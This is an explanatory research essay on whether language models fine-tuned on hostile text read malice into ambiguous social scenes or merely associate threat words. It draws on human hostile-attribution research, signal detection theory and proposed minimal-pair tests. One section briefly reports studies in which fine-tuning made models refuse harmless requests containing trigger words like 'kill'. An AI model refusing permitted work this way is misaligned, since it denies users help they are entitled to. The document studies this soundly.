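# Do fine-tuned language models read hostile intent into ambiguous social scenes, or only associate words?

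## Hostile attribution bias in people and how it is measured

Hostile attribution bias is the tendency to judge that someone meant harm when the evidence leaves the intent unclear. Suppose a child opens a door and knocks over a tower of blocks that another child has built behind it. The first child may not have known the tower was there, or may have wanted to knock it down. A person with a strong bias will tend to think the child did it on purpose, and will judge many other ambiguous scenes the same way.

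Psychologists first studied the bias as a cause of childhood aggression and later in research on paranoia. Researchers can now ask the same question about language models, the programs behind chatbots, because the models can answer the psychologists' questionnaires in fluent prose. A model with further training on hostile text may write that the child at the door did it on purpose. The training may have changed how the model judges intent, or it may only have made words of threat and malice more likely in whatever the model writes. The human research provides the scenes and scoring rules for telling these explanations apart, and psychologists have had to deal with a version of the same problem in people.

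### Dodge's studies of aggressive boys

The concept grew out of a failed intervention. In the 1970s, a prominent hypothesis was that aggressive children are poor at seeing things from another person's position. The psychologist Kenneth Dodge recounts in *Children's Defensive Mindset* (2024) that he trained rejected, aggressive 12-year-old boys in this skill, using video to show them what other children saw. A randomised trial found no effect on their behaviour. Dodge then began to study what these boys assumed about other people's intentions.

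In his doctoral research, published in 1980, he asked boys aged 7 to 12 to imagine a classmate doing something with a bad result, such as spilling milk on their lap. Half the boys were chronically aggressive, according to their teachers and classmates. Each boy explained why the classmate had done it and said what he would do next. The aggressive boys gave a hostile explanation 25% of the time and the others 17%. Boys said they would retaliate in 60% of the cases where they saw hostile intent and 26% of the cases where they saw benign intent.

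A second experiment used a staged event instead of an imagined one. Each boy worked on a puzzle for a prize, then took a break, during which he heard a recording over an intercom and believed it was a rival entering the room where he had left his puzzle. In the hostile version, the rival said he would wreck the puzzle. In the benign version, he tried to help and dropped it. In the ambiguous version, he only remarked on how much was done before a crash followed. The puzzle was ruined in every version. Dodge then left the boy alone with the rival's puzzle and filmed what he did. After the hostile recording, 47% of the aggressive boys and 40% of the others retaliated. After the benign recording, none did. The groups differed clearly only after the ambiguous recording, when 20% of the aggressive boys retaliated, compared with 7% of the others.

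These boys could evidently use information about intent when they had it. In later work with filmed scenes, aggressive children were less accurate than others at recognising helpful intent but more accurate at recognising truly hostile intent. A general lack of social skill would not produce that pattern, but a lower threshold for calling an act hostile would, because children would correctly identify more hostile acts and also mistake more harmless acts for hostile ones.

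### Where the judgement of intent sits

In 1994, Nicki Crick and Dodge made the bias part of a larger model of social information processing. Verhoef, van Dijk and de Castro (2022) list the model's six steps in *A Dual-Mode Social-Information-Processing Model*. In the example of the fallen tower, the builder first takes in cues, such as the crash and the look on the other child's face. The second step is interpretation, when the builder judges whether the other child meant it. Third, the builder settles on a goal, perhaps to get even or to save the friendship. In the fourth step the builder thinks of possible responses, in the fifth weighs them, and in the sixth carries one out. At every step the builder draws on social knowledge built up from earlier encounters. Dodge's more recent version puts emotion at the third step and treats goals as part of it, but the judgment of intent stays at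 the second.

An aggressive response is poor evidence of a hostile reading, because other steps come between the two. Dodge describes studies in which depressed children attributed hostile intent much as aggressive children did, but judged retaliation to be a bad idea and preferred to withdraw. Conversely, a bully may hit another child to get a toy without believing that the child meant any harm. A measure of the bias therefore has to capture the second step, interpreting intent, without picking up the later ones.

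### Open answers: the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire

The best-known measure for adults came from paranoia research. Combs, Penn and colleagues (2007), in *The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire (AIHQ)*, began with 25 short scenes that all end badly for the reader. They asked 200 students to rate each scene from 1 (accidental) to 7 (intentional), with 4 marked as uncertain. The five highest-rated scenes, averaging 6.25 to 6.55, became the intentional set. The five lowest, averaging 1.31 to 2.22, became the accidental set, and five scenes averaging 3.89 to 4.23 became the ambiguous set. The ambiguous scenes are therefore those that readers, on average, placed almost exactly halfway between accidental and intentional.

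A further 322 students then took the 15-scene test. In one scene, the reader walks past some teenagers at a mall and hears them start to laugh. The respondent imagines being there and goes through five tasks:

1. write down why the other person acted that way;
2. rate from 1 to 6 whether the person did it on purpose;
3. rate from 1 to 5 how angry it would make the respondent;
4. rate from 1 to 5 how much the respondent would blame the person;
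5. write down what the respondent would do about it.

Two trained raters independently score the first written answer for hostility and the last for aggression, each from 1 to 5. The raters agreed very closely, with coefficients above 0.9 for both scores. The three self-ratings correlated so strongly that Combs and colleagues averaged them into a single blame score. More recently, researchers have also used language models to score written answers in this way.

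That average suits paranoia research but is less useful for studying intent alone, because it mixes the judgement that an act was deliberate with the anger that follows. Other researchers have kept the parts separate. *Exploring the Role of Meditation and Dispositional Mindfulness on Social Cognition Domains* (Campos, Modrego-Alarcón and colleagues, 2019), for instance, treated intent, anger and blame as three subscales. The hostility and aggression scores also measure different things. *Relationship of neurocognitive ability, perspective taking, and psychoticism with hostile attribution bias* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested 184 healthy young adults and found that hostility on the ambiguous scenes correlated 0.60 with blame but only 0.07 with aggression, which concerns what the person would do next.

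### Fixed answers

Many questionnaires avoid the need for human raters by supplying the explanations themselves. Hartmann, Ueno and Schwenck (2020), in *Attributional and attentional bias in children with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits*, gave children ten ambiguous stories, each with two hostile and two benign explanations to choose from, and then asked whether the act was meant to be mean. *High quality implementation of 4Rs + MTP increases classroom emotional support* describes a version in which one benign option is that the ball slipped and one hostile option is that the student was being mean. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Hostile attribution bias and angry rumination*, used a questionnaire in which respondents read eight ambiguous scenes and, instead of choosing an explanation, rate how likely each one is from 0 to 3. The score is the sum of the 16 hostile items.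 Among 941 Chinese undergraduates, scores taken six months apart correlated at 0.61, so the questionnaire measures something fairly stable.

Fixed answer choices are quick to score, but they may suggest a hostile reading that the person would not have thought of. *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, a study of a Brazilian birth cohort, found hostile attribution in just over two-thirds of its 4-year-olds. According to its discussion section, the closed question, which asked whether the character was mean, may have prompted some of those answers. *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully-victims* combined open and fixed questions. The experimenter first asked an open question and offered a choice only if the answer showed neither a hostile nor a benign reading, which was the case for 37% of responses.

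Open answers are in the respondent's own words, but a rater has to decide what they imply about intent, and harsh vocabulary may raise the score even when the respondent never claims that anyone meant harm. Combs and colleagues caution that raters may not process an answer the way the respondent did. In their data, self-rated blame scores were more consistently related to paranoia than the raters' scores were.

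### Why the ambiguous scenes carry the weight

A hostile answer to an intentional scene is correct. The accidental scenes contain an intent cue, meaning information about whether the actor meant the result, so a hostile answer there means that the reader missed the cue or set it aside. Only the ambiguous scenes leave intent open, so that a hostile answer can reflect the reader's own bias. The hostility ratings in Combs and colleagues fit this logic. They correlated with paranoia at 0.29 on ambiguous scenes, but at only 0.07 on intentional scenes and 0.12 on accidental ones, neither distinguishable from zero. The blame score fit less clearly, because it correlated with paranoia on all three sets, though most strongly on the ambiguous one (0.44, against 0.26 and 0.29 on the other two).

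Someone who scores high on every scene needs a different explanation, which may be a habit of using harsh language or of judging acts by how badly they turn out. Young children tend to judge by outcomes, and *Was it meant to be mean?* considered whether apparent bias between the ages of 3 and 7 is really an undeveloped skill at reading intentions. Accidental scenes help identify this tendency, since a child who judges by the damage alone will call those hostile too.

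The kind of ambiguity also seems to matter. In *It's not just what you say, it's how you say it too*, adolescents judged social comments that varied in content and tone of voice. More aggressive adolescents heard more hostility when the content was ambiguous and the tone neutral, but not when a positive comment came in a tone that did not match it. The bias apparently has more to do with interpreting sparse cues than with resolving conflicting ones.

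No particular rate of hostile answers counts as normal, so a score can only be called biased relative to a comparison group. Dodge reports a study of 1,299 eight-year-olds in 12 cultural groups, in which the share of hostile attributions ranged from 17% in Jinan, China, to 54% in Zarqa, Jordan.

### How strongly the bias goes with aggression

The largest synthesis, *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues, 2019), combined 219 effects from 111 studies with 29,272 children. It found a modest link between hostile intent attribution and aggression, with an average effect of d = 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.39). The statistic d gives the difference between two groups in standard deviations. At 0.33, about 63% of aggressive children would score higher on hostile attribution than the average non-aggressive child, compared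 with 50% if there were no link. A 2002 meta-analysis of 41 studies put the figure at 0.35.

The strength of the link also varies widely, with differences between studies accounting for 69% of the variance in the effects. The link was stronger in clinically referred children (0.48) than in children from the general population (0.27), and it reached 0.61 in samples that were both aggressive and rejected by their peers. It was 1.33 in staged encounters with a real peer, far higher than for any written or filmed scene, but that figure comes from two studies and 57 children. Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues take it as a sign that the bias matters most when a child is emotionally involved.

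Dodge holds that the bias drives reactive aggression, which is a hot-tempered response to a perceived provocation, but not calculated aggression, which pursues a reward. The meta-analysis did not confirm this prediction. It found effect sizes of 0.36 for reactive aggression and 0.33 for aggression in general, which do not differ reliably. This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it may seem, because the meta-analysis excluded data on calculated aggression and so did not compare the two kinds directly.

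It is harder to say whether the bias causes aggression. In the 12-culture study, hostile attributions at age 10 predicted growth in aggression between 9 and 11, even after accounting for how aggressive the children already were. Attempts to train the bias away have had less encouraging results. In *The Effects of Cognitive Bias Modification on Hostile Interpretation Bias*, AlMoghrabi, Verhoef and colleagues (2024) found a significant reduction in aggression only when people reported their own behaviour. On other measures the effect was small, and it fell to zero once they excluded one outlying study.

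### Accessible ideas and primed words

Psychologists have long suspected that hostile attribution bias comes partly from plain association, not only from slanted judgement. *Effects of anger and trigger identity on triggered displaced aggression* outlines a theory in which a provocation activates a network of aggression-related memories, and the active network then supplies a hostile explanation for the next minor annoyance. If this theory is right, hostile words alone might be enough to start the process.

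A 1979 experiment by Srull and Wyer seemed to show that exposure to hostile words makes people judge others as more hostile. People who had unscrambled sentences with hostile content rated a man in an unrelated story about three points more hostile on a ten-point scale. Later studies have not reproduced this result. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021) report in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* that a 2018 replication found a difference of 0.07 points, with a significant effect in only one of its 26 laboratories. Critics blamed the noisy lecture halls where it was run, so McCarthy and colleagues repeated the task in 29 laboratories under quieter conditions, with 24 of the 30 sentences hostile in the priming group. The close replication gave d = 0.09 with 2,123 participants. A second version, in which each laboratory wrote and pretested its own material,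 gave d = 0.05 with 2,579. Neither effect differed reliably from zero, and the researchers advised their colleagues to stop looking for the effect with such methods.

Lasting associations have better support. Dodge describes a study that asked children to talk freely about their peers and scored how readily aggressive ideas came up. The more readily they did, the more aggressive teachers found the children, both at the time and several years later. Associations with a social group can have a similar effect. In *Racial and behavioral cues in Black and White children's perceptions*, Sagar and Schofield showed ambiguously aggressive acts to 40 Black and 40 White sixth-grade boys, who rated the acts as more mean and threatening when the person doing them was Black. The behaviour was ambiguous in either case, so the stereotype must have caused the difference, but it could have acted as a bare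 association or as a belief about what such a person probably intends.

The most telling result on the difference between reading intent and associating words comes from a 1996 study by Zelli and colleagues, as reported by Verhoef, van Dijk and de Castro. A memory test showed that people who described themselves as aggressive spontaneously took sentences about behaviour as more aggressive than other people did. The difference disappeared when the researchers told them to think about the actor's motives. Verhoef, van Dijk and de Castro include this in their model as an automatic mode, in which a cue triggers a feeling and an impulse through learned links and the child never represents the other person's intent. Children judge intent in a slower, reflective mode. On this account, some of what is counted as hostile attribution in people involves no attribution, and a questionnaire that asks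 for a considered explanation may miss it.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Further training of a language model has more in common with a lasting association than with a passing prime, because it changes the model itself. A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score *s* for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

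p(w) = exp(s_w) / Σ exp(s_v)

where the sum runs over all tokens *v*. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The scores depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, developers adjust them on an enormous body of text to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The resulting pre-trained model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make assistants, and researchers can use it again to make a model hostile. To see what a round of fine-tuning did, researchers compare the result with its parent model, which is the model just before that round. Fine-tuning only makes the chosen examples more probable, without specifying whether the model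 should change in how it handles evidence about intent or in how readily it produces certain words.

Simple arithmetic shows why reading hostile intent into a scene is hard to separate from favoring a word. Suppose a model must finish its answer with either "accident" or "purpose". In the tower scene, "accident" scores one point higher, so "purpose" has a probability of 27%. If fine-tuning then adds two points to "purpose" in every context, that probability rises to 73%. In a clearly accidental scene, where "accident" had led by five points, the probability of "purpose" rises only from 0.7% to about 5%, and in a clearly deliberate scene it rises from 99.3% to 99.9%. Raising one word's score equally everywhere can therefore change answers a lot on ambiguous scenes and very little on clear ones, which is the same pattern that marks hostile attribution bias in people.

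## Hostile attribution, word association and the other explanations

A high score for hostile answers can have several causes, and telling them apart takes definitions exact enough to predict different answers.

### Hostile attribution as a lower threshold

We have to define hostile attribution bias in a language model by its pattern of answers over many scenes. A fine-tuned model shows the bias if it still separates clear malice from clear accident about as well as its parent model, but needs less evidence to answer "malice". The aggressive boys Dodge studied roughly fit this description.

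Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to study judgements on uncertain evidence, measures both halves of the definition. Suppose that each scene gives the model some amount of evidence for malice. The amounts average 0 for accidental scenes and a higher value, d′ ("d-prime"), for malicious ones, and both groups spread around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model answers "malice" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, *k*. The model's sensitivity, d′, measures how well it distinguishes the two kinds of scene. The criterion, *c*, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages.

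Researchers cannot see the evidence, but they can work out both quantities from two percentages. The hit rate H is the share of malicious scenes that the model calls malicious, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of accidental scenes that it calls malicious. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.16) is about −1, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.98) is about 2. Since z(FA) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k, it follows that:

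d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A negative *c* means that the model answers "malice" readily, and a positive *c* means that it does so reluctantly.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example with two people taking a memory test for faces. One recognises 84% of the faces seen before and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The other's rates are 98% and 50%. The second person gets fewer answers right overall (74% against 84%), but d′ is 2.0 for both, and only the criterion differs, at 0 and −1. If these were the hit and false-alarm rates of a parent model and its fine-tuned version, the fine-tuned model would have lost accuracy without losing any ability to tell malice from accident. For ambiguous scenes midway between the malicious and accidental ones, the share of "malice" answers would rise from 50% to 84%.

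This calculation requires both kinds of clear scene. As Wixted points out, a person who answers "yes" to 25 old faces may have a perfect memory or may answer "yes" to everything, and only testing with new faces can show which. The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire includes only five clear scenes of each kind. If a model gets all ten right, z is infinite. A standard correction counts five out of five as four and a half, which caps d′ at about 2.6. A study of sensitivity in models would need many more scenes.

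*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied the method to 13 language models, giving each the same requests under different system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a user's message. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm. The criterion averaged 0.55 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 under prompts that favoured refusing, and it was higher under the answering prompts in all 13 models. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on d′. *Mistrust and negative self-esteem* separates the same two measures in people's judgements of whether a face looks trustworthy.

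The formulas assume that both groups of scenes have the same spread, which may not hold. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on factual questions in 168,000 trials and found unequal spreads in all of them, with slopes from 0.52 to 0.84, where 1 would mean equal spreads. With a slope of 0.6, a move from 16% to 50% false alarms would lower the calculated d′ by 0.4 even if only the threshold had changed. Researchers can guard against this error by collecting graded ratings and calculating how often a malicious scene gets a higher rating than an accidental one. They should also use the same temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words) for both models, because Cacioli found that it affected sensitivity and criterion together.

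### What a shifted criterion leaves open

Hostile attribution predicts a lower criterion with the same d′, but other causes can produce this pattern too. Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrated this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outward. Their simulated observers called lines of 5 and 7 cm "short" or "long". Outward tails made each line look 13% longer and inward tails 13% shorter, while the observers' cut-off stayed at 6 cm. The tails changed only how long the lines looked, yet the effect appeared in the criterion, *c*, and not in d′.

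The opposite case produces the same numbers. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* describes a person who watches for a faint light and then learns that each missed light will cost money. The person now reports a light more often, both when one appears and when none does, with no change in sensitivity. They may be pressing the button more often without seeing any more lights.

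A fine-tuned model could likewise treat the same scene as stronger evidence of malice, need less evidence before it answers "malice", or favour the word that happens to express a hostile answer. The first two changes concern evidence about intent, so they count as hostile attribution here, but a preference for the word does not.

Reversing the question can expose a preference for "yes". A model with a hostile bias will tend to answer "yes" when asked whether the child meant to knock down the tower, and "no" when asked whether it was an accident. A model that merely favours "yes" will give that answer both times.

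Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used this method on questions about whether a tool would help in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. They scored the evidence from −3 to +3 by a fixed rule and found the score at which each model switched from "no" to "yes". A preference for "no" raises that switching point in the normal wording and lowers it by the same amount in the reversed wording. The average of the two is therefore the threshold on the evidence, and half the difference is the word preference. Of the 16 models tested, four had a preference for "no" of three to four points and a threshold close to zero. The other twelve were still reluctant to endorse using the tool after correcting for word preference. Apparent hostility could likewise reflect a word preference in some models and a real threshold on the evidence in others.

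### Two kinds of word association

A lexical association is a link between words that affects the answer regardless of the evidence about intent in the scene. The association can come from words in the scene or in the answer.

If the model only associates words, threat words in the scene trigger a hostile reply. Such a model might call a friend's missed greeting deliberate if the friend was on the way to a talk about heart attacks, but not if the talk was about gardening. It would also call many accidents deliberate if their descriptions contained threat words, and would judge scenes without such words much as the model it was fine-tuned from does.

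Work on refusals has shown that fine-tuning can create triggers like this. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes five versions of a training set with the same 256 harmful requests. In each version, about 51 replies included a statement of refusal, all of them to requests containing one chosen word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"). The model trained on each version became less willing to help with harmless requests containing that version's word, but its answers to other requests stayed largely the same.

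Triggers need not be threat words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that the harmless wording left after harmful words are removed from a training example can trigger a refusal. Similarly, after hostile fine-tuning, a model might give a hostile answer to a test scene because the scene opens like the training examples. A study that controlled only for words like "attack" would miss this. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that adding single "courage words", such as "poetic" or "whimsical", to an otherwise unchanged request can make a refusal less likely. All three works concern refusal, so they establish how such triggers can arise, but not that triggers explain hostile readings of social scenes.

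In the second case, threat words have become more likely in every answer, whether or not the scene contains any. A model might explain a missed greeting as an "attack" and also describe a recipe as "brutal". Raters who score written answers for hostility could mistake this vocabulary for a judgement about intent. Hostile answers should become rarer if the model has to choose between neutral labels such as A and B, provided that the researchers swap which label stands for malice. They would not become rarer if the model instead had a lower threshold of evidence for inferring malice.

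### Negativity, reporting, persona and comprehension

Four further explanations have little to do with particular words.

If the explanation is general negativity, the model should give gloomier answers about how bad the damage was, how competent the actor was and how the day will turn out, as well as more hostile readings of intent. A hostile attribution bias should affect judgements of intent more than the other answers. The two can be hard to separate, as Wu and Shi (2026) found in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, using a scenario about a doctor who reports a colleague's false billing. They used steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity, to make the model rate the doctor's wish to harm the colleague as highly as people do. Its rating of the doctor's self-interest, which had been 0.89 points below the human level on a six-point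 scale, rose to within 0.06 of it. Its rating of the doctor's concern for others also rose, so the change was not just a darker view of the doctor. A study of hostile attribution therefore needs questions about other motives, good and bad, to establish that a change is specific to malice.

Reporting bias is a difference between the motive indicated by a model's internal state and the motive given in its answers. Fine-tuning could change the answers while leaving the internal indication of malice as it was in the parent model. The answers might then look exactly like hostile attribution on every scene because, as Wu and Shi point out, reporting bias and hostile attribution can predict the same ratings. Distinguishing them requires a measurement inside the model.

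A hostile persona is a hostile character whose manner and views the model adopts in its answers. Such a character would probably read malice into unclear scenes, so this explanation can include a lower threshold for inferring hostile intent. The explanation also predicts insults, threats and an unfriendly self-description in tasks that involve no judgement of intent. The bias should weaken when the model is instructed to play a different character, such as a careful judge. That result would only suggest a persona, because instructions can also shift a threshold directly, as they did in Gupta and Tanwisuth's refusal experiment.

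Lost comprehension means the model has become worse at using information about intent. Its d′ falls, and its answers to clear malice and clear accidents become more similar. *The assessment of intention-cue detection skills in children* describes a test of the corresponding skill, in which 176 children watched videos of one child provoking another and had to tell different intentions apart. Van Dijk and colleagues (2018) found that young children with a hostile bias did not lack this skill, but relied more than others on how bad the outcome was. A model could do the same, and would then give more hostile answers to accidents that cause more damage.

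Training can reduce a model's sensitivity. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six pre-trained models and their later versions whether German texts were written by a person or by AI. Training as an assistant lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, but the same training improved judgments of whether negated statements were true, correcting answers that several pre-trained models had got wrong. In the authorship task, simple classifiers could still use the models' internal activity to tell the two kinds of text apart, so the models had kept information that they did not use in their answers. If d′ fell on social scenes, it would likewise be unclear whether the model no longer registered intent or only failed to use it in answering.

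Laubrock also found that some answers ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A shift of the criterion cannot cause this, because it moves all answers in the same direction. In a further experiment, including 2,000 correctly labelled news texts in the fine-tuning data improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but inverted them on chat messages. A model that still separates malice from accident in scenes like its training examples may therefore fail to do so in other scenes.

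### An invented example with four kinds of scene

The following example shows how a few well-chosen scenes can separate hostile attribution from the two kinds of word association. Every number and scene in it is invented. Suppose that a parent model answers "malice" to about 20% of unclear scenes and to almost no accidents, and that threat words make no difference to it. After fine-tuning on hostile text, the researchers test the model on four kinds of scene:

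- **Unclear intent, no threat words.** A colleague sends out an invitation to a talk on garden plants, and your name is not on the list.
- **Unclear intent, threat words.** The same thing happens, but the talk is about how killer cells attack a virus.
- **Clear accident, threat words.** The talk is about killer cells again, but a software fault dropped your name and the colleague rings to apologise.
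- **No actor, threat words.** Lightning kills the power to the mail server, and nobody receives the invitation to the talk on killer cells.

The table gives the percentage of hostile answers under each explanation.

| Scene | Hostile attribution | Threat words in the scene trigger the answer | Changed answer vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear intent, no threat words | 60 | 22 | 60 |
| Unclear intent, threat words | 62 | 65 | 62 |
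| Clear accident, threat words | 15 | 60 | 58 |
| No actor, threat words | 5 | 55 | 50 |

Hostile attribution predicts that the model's answers are mostly hostile when intent is unclear, with or without threat words, and rarely hostile when the scene explains the mishap or contains nobody who could have meant it. Word association predicts that the model answers as it did before fine-tuning when the scene mentions a talk on garden plants, but gives hostile answers when the scene mentions killer cells, even if lightning caused the mishap. A changed vocabulary predicts that about half or more of the answers are hostile, whatever the scene contains.

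Under the three explanations, a questionnaire made up only of unclear scenes with threat words would yield 62%, 65% and 62%. A slightly stronger or weaker trigger would erase the three-point difference. More scenes of the same kind would measure these figures more precisely but would not move them further apart. The ambiguous stories that Hartmann and colleagues used would have the same weakness if they contained threat words.

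Comparing conditions can separate these explanations. *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts* likewise explains that one simple two-choice task cannot separate a bias in what an animal sees from a bias in how it decides, but that two or more conditions can, if researchers know how the biases in them relate. In the invented example, removing the threat words from an unclear scene lowers the rate from 65% to 22%, which identifies the trigger. Making the accident clear lowers the rate from 62% to 15%, which identifies hostile attribution.

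The example assumes a change of vocabulary strong enough to outweigh almost all of the scene's effect. A milder change would go undetected, like the two-point bonus for "purpose" in the earlier arithmetic, which produced a pattern much like the hostile attribution column. Researchers need reversed questions and neutral answer labels to detect it. The changed-vocabulary column would also fit a model that had stopped understanding the scenes, so the researchers would have to check comprehension with plain questions, such as whether the colleague knew about the software fault. Reporting bias could reproduce the hostile attribution column exactly.

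### The objection that everything is association

Some critics would say that these comparisons miss the point, because a language model has nothing but associations between words. The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. A language model produces an answer by calculating which tokens are likely to follow the text so far.
2. It learned to do so from patterns in how words occur together.
3. Anything learned from such patterns is word association.
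4. To read intent is to form a belief about another person's mind, and word association does not supply beliefs.

If this argument is right, a model never reads hostile intent into a scene, and there is no real question about whether it does so or only associates words. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports the argument by describing language models as systems that complete patterns and do not form beliefs or models of the world. According to an article in Scientific American, a model can also tell reliable claims from unreliable ones only by analogy to earlier patterns of language.

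The first premise is correct, and the second is roughly correct, although developers also train models on graded answers. The third defines "association" too broadly, so that it covers every column of the table. A model that calls 15% of clear accidents malicious and one that calls 60% of them malicious would both be associating words in this sense, but they would treat people very differently. We learn more by asking which features of the scene the answer depends on. In the narrower sense used here, an association ignores the information about intent in the scene, and experiments can test for that.

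Dong and colleagues' questions about tools show why the narrower sense matters. The questions come in sets of four, such as a humidifier and a dehumidifier each paired with a dry room and a wet one. The humidifier helps only in the dry room and the dehumidifier only in the wet one. If each word added a fixed amount to the score for "yes", the two questions that deserve a "yes" would have the same total score as the two that deserve a "no", because both pairs contain the same words. No cut-off could then put both "yes" questions above it and both "no" questions below it. A classifier trained on the wording did no better than chance on new situations with unfamiliar tools. Yet in 19 of 21 language models whose thresholds could be measured well, "yes" answers became significantly more common once a tool no longer made things worse, so those answers depended on how the words combined.

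The evidence about motives is similar, though less tidy. Wu and Shi had a model complete a sentence explaining why an insurance employee had acted as he did after learning that colleagues had misled customers. At most 1% of its completions mentioned a wish to harm or get back at the colleagues. With an added sentence that gave the employee a grudge, between 55% and 93% did, depending on what he had done. With a sentence of about the same length about moving an armchair instead, between 0% and 7% did. The model was evidently responding to more than an extra sentence, but the grudge sentence also added unfriendly words, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of an intent cue from that of its vocabulary.

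Any intent cue in a written scene consists of words, so word association is always hard to rule out. A model might have learned that "by accident" and "apologised" go with harmless explanations, and could then pass a simple test by association alone. Researchers can make this explanation less likely by expressing the same cue in many ways, including some without stock phrases, but a critic can always propose a more complicated association that would give the same answers.

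The fourth premise also survives. Even a perfect match with the hostile attribution column would show only that the model's answers follow evidence about intent, and some would deny that this amounts to a belief about anyone's mind. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing beliefs and intentions to a system is justified to the extent that it helps explain and predict the system's behaviour. On that view, a model that fits the column could be described as reading hostile intent. Anyone who thinks belief requires more than predictable behaviour will need an argument that no set of scenes can provide.

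## Tests that change the words and keep the intent

The invented scenes about killer cells separated hostile attribution from word association because they varied the threat words and the evidence about intent independently. A real study would need many pairs of scenes, with the scenes in each pair differing in only one respect. Researchers would give both scenes to the fine-tuned model and to its parent model, then check whether fine-tuning had changed how much the responses to the two scenes differed.

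Percentages can mislead here. Suppose the parent model gives hostile answers to 2% of plain scenes and 5% of the same scenes with threat words, and the fine-tuned model to 20% and 40%. The gap has grown from 3 points to 20, as if the model had learned to react to threat words. But a general shift towards hostile answers would do the same, because percentages close to zero have little room to differ. Researchers can correct for this by converting each share *p* into log-odds:

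L = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, a fixed bonus for the hostile answer shifts every scene's score by the same amount. The gap in the example is 0.95 before fine-tuning and 0.98 after, so the threat words have gained almost no influence.

### Changing the threat words

The simplest control gives a threat word a harmless meaning:

- Maya killed the lights while Tom was still reading.
- Maya switched off the lights while Tom was still reading.

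In both versions, it is unclear whether Maya knew Tom was there. If fine-tuning increases hostile answers to both by the same amount, the word "killed" is not causing the increase. The cause could still be a lower threshold, a hostile persona, general negativity or a changed answer vocabulary, since each would affect both versions.

The two versions also have to mean the same thing to people. "Killed the lights" may sound more abrupt and therefore less friendly. Researchers should ask people to rate both versions on a scale from accidental to intentional, as Combs and colleagues did to sort their scenes, and drop any pair whose ratings differ.

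*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) collects many harmless uses of threatening words, including idioms ("kill time"), acceptable targets (weeds) and fictional settings (stealing a car in a video game). It tests each double meaning only once, so that no single odd word can decide the result. Replacing the threatening words may not be enough, because ordinary wording can become a trigger too, as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* shows for refusals. A careful study would also retell the scene with a different opening and sentence structure.

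The opposite control describes malice without threat words:

- Ben wanted to kill Aisha's chances, so he told her that her nine o'clock interview was at ten.
- Ben wanted Aisha to miss out, so he told her that her nine o'clock interview was at ten.

A model that finds malice only where threat words appear will overlook it when the text says only that Ben wants Aisha to miss out. If the fine-tuned model recognises the malice in both versions as readily as its parent does, it does not depend on threat words and can still understand plainly described malice. This pair cannot be used to detect a hostile bias, because the hostile answer is correct in both versions.

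### Changing the evidence about intent

Another kind of pair changes one intent cue and leaves everything else alone:

- Priya had just seen Sam coming when she let the door close in his face.
- Priya had just seen the time when she let the door close in his face.

A model with a hostile bias may give more hostile answers to both versions than its parent does, but it should still judge Priya more harshly if she saw Sam coming. If that difference disappears, the model either can no longer understand the scene or gives hostile answers regardless of it; neither explanation fits if the difference remains. Several wordings of an intent cue are safer than one, so another version could say that Sam had just waved to her.

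Negation allows a stricter test, because the word "harm" can appear in both versions:

- Because he wanted to harm her, Leo told the manager about Ana's mistake.
- Although he did not want to harm her, Leo told the manager about Ana's mistake.

If the word "harm" alone triggers hostile answers, it will do so in both versions. But the pair is an imperfect test, because denying a wish to harm brings harm to mind, and even careful readers may trust Leo less than if nobody had mentioned it. A fairer test would use four versions, in which Leo wants to harm Ana, does not want to harm her, wants to help her, or does not want to help her. Adding "not" should make answers less hostile before "harm" and more hostile before "help". A model that only gives each word a fixed score cannot produce that pattern, just as it could not answer Dong and colleagues' questions about humidifiers. Researchers should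 also check that the parent model passes, because Laubrock found that several pre-trained models misjudged negated statements. They can use the same sentences to test a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as motive from a model's internal activity.

Some events have no actor at all:

- A neighbour moving a ladder smashed Nadia's car window.
- A falling branch smashed Nadia's car window.

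Researchers can ask about both the branch and the neighbour, "Did anyone mean this to happen?" "Why did they do it?" would not work, because it assumes that somebody did it. A "yes" for the branch points to a trigger word such as "smashed", or to a model that now gives hostile answers to everything. A "no" for the branch and a "yes" for the neighbour counts against both explanations, but is compatible with a lower threshold or a hostile persona. Written explanations help in interpreting a "yes" for the branch, because a very suspicious model might invent someone who had sawn through it, which would be hostile attribution.

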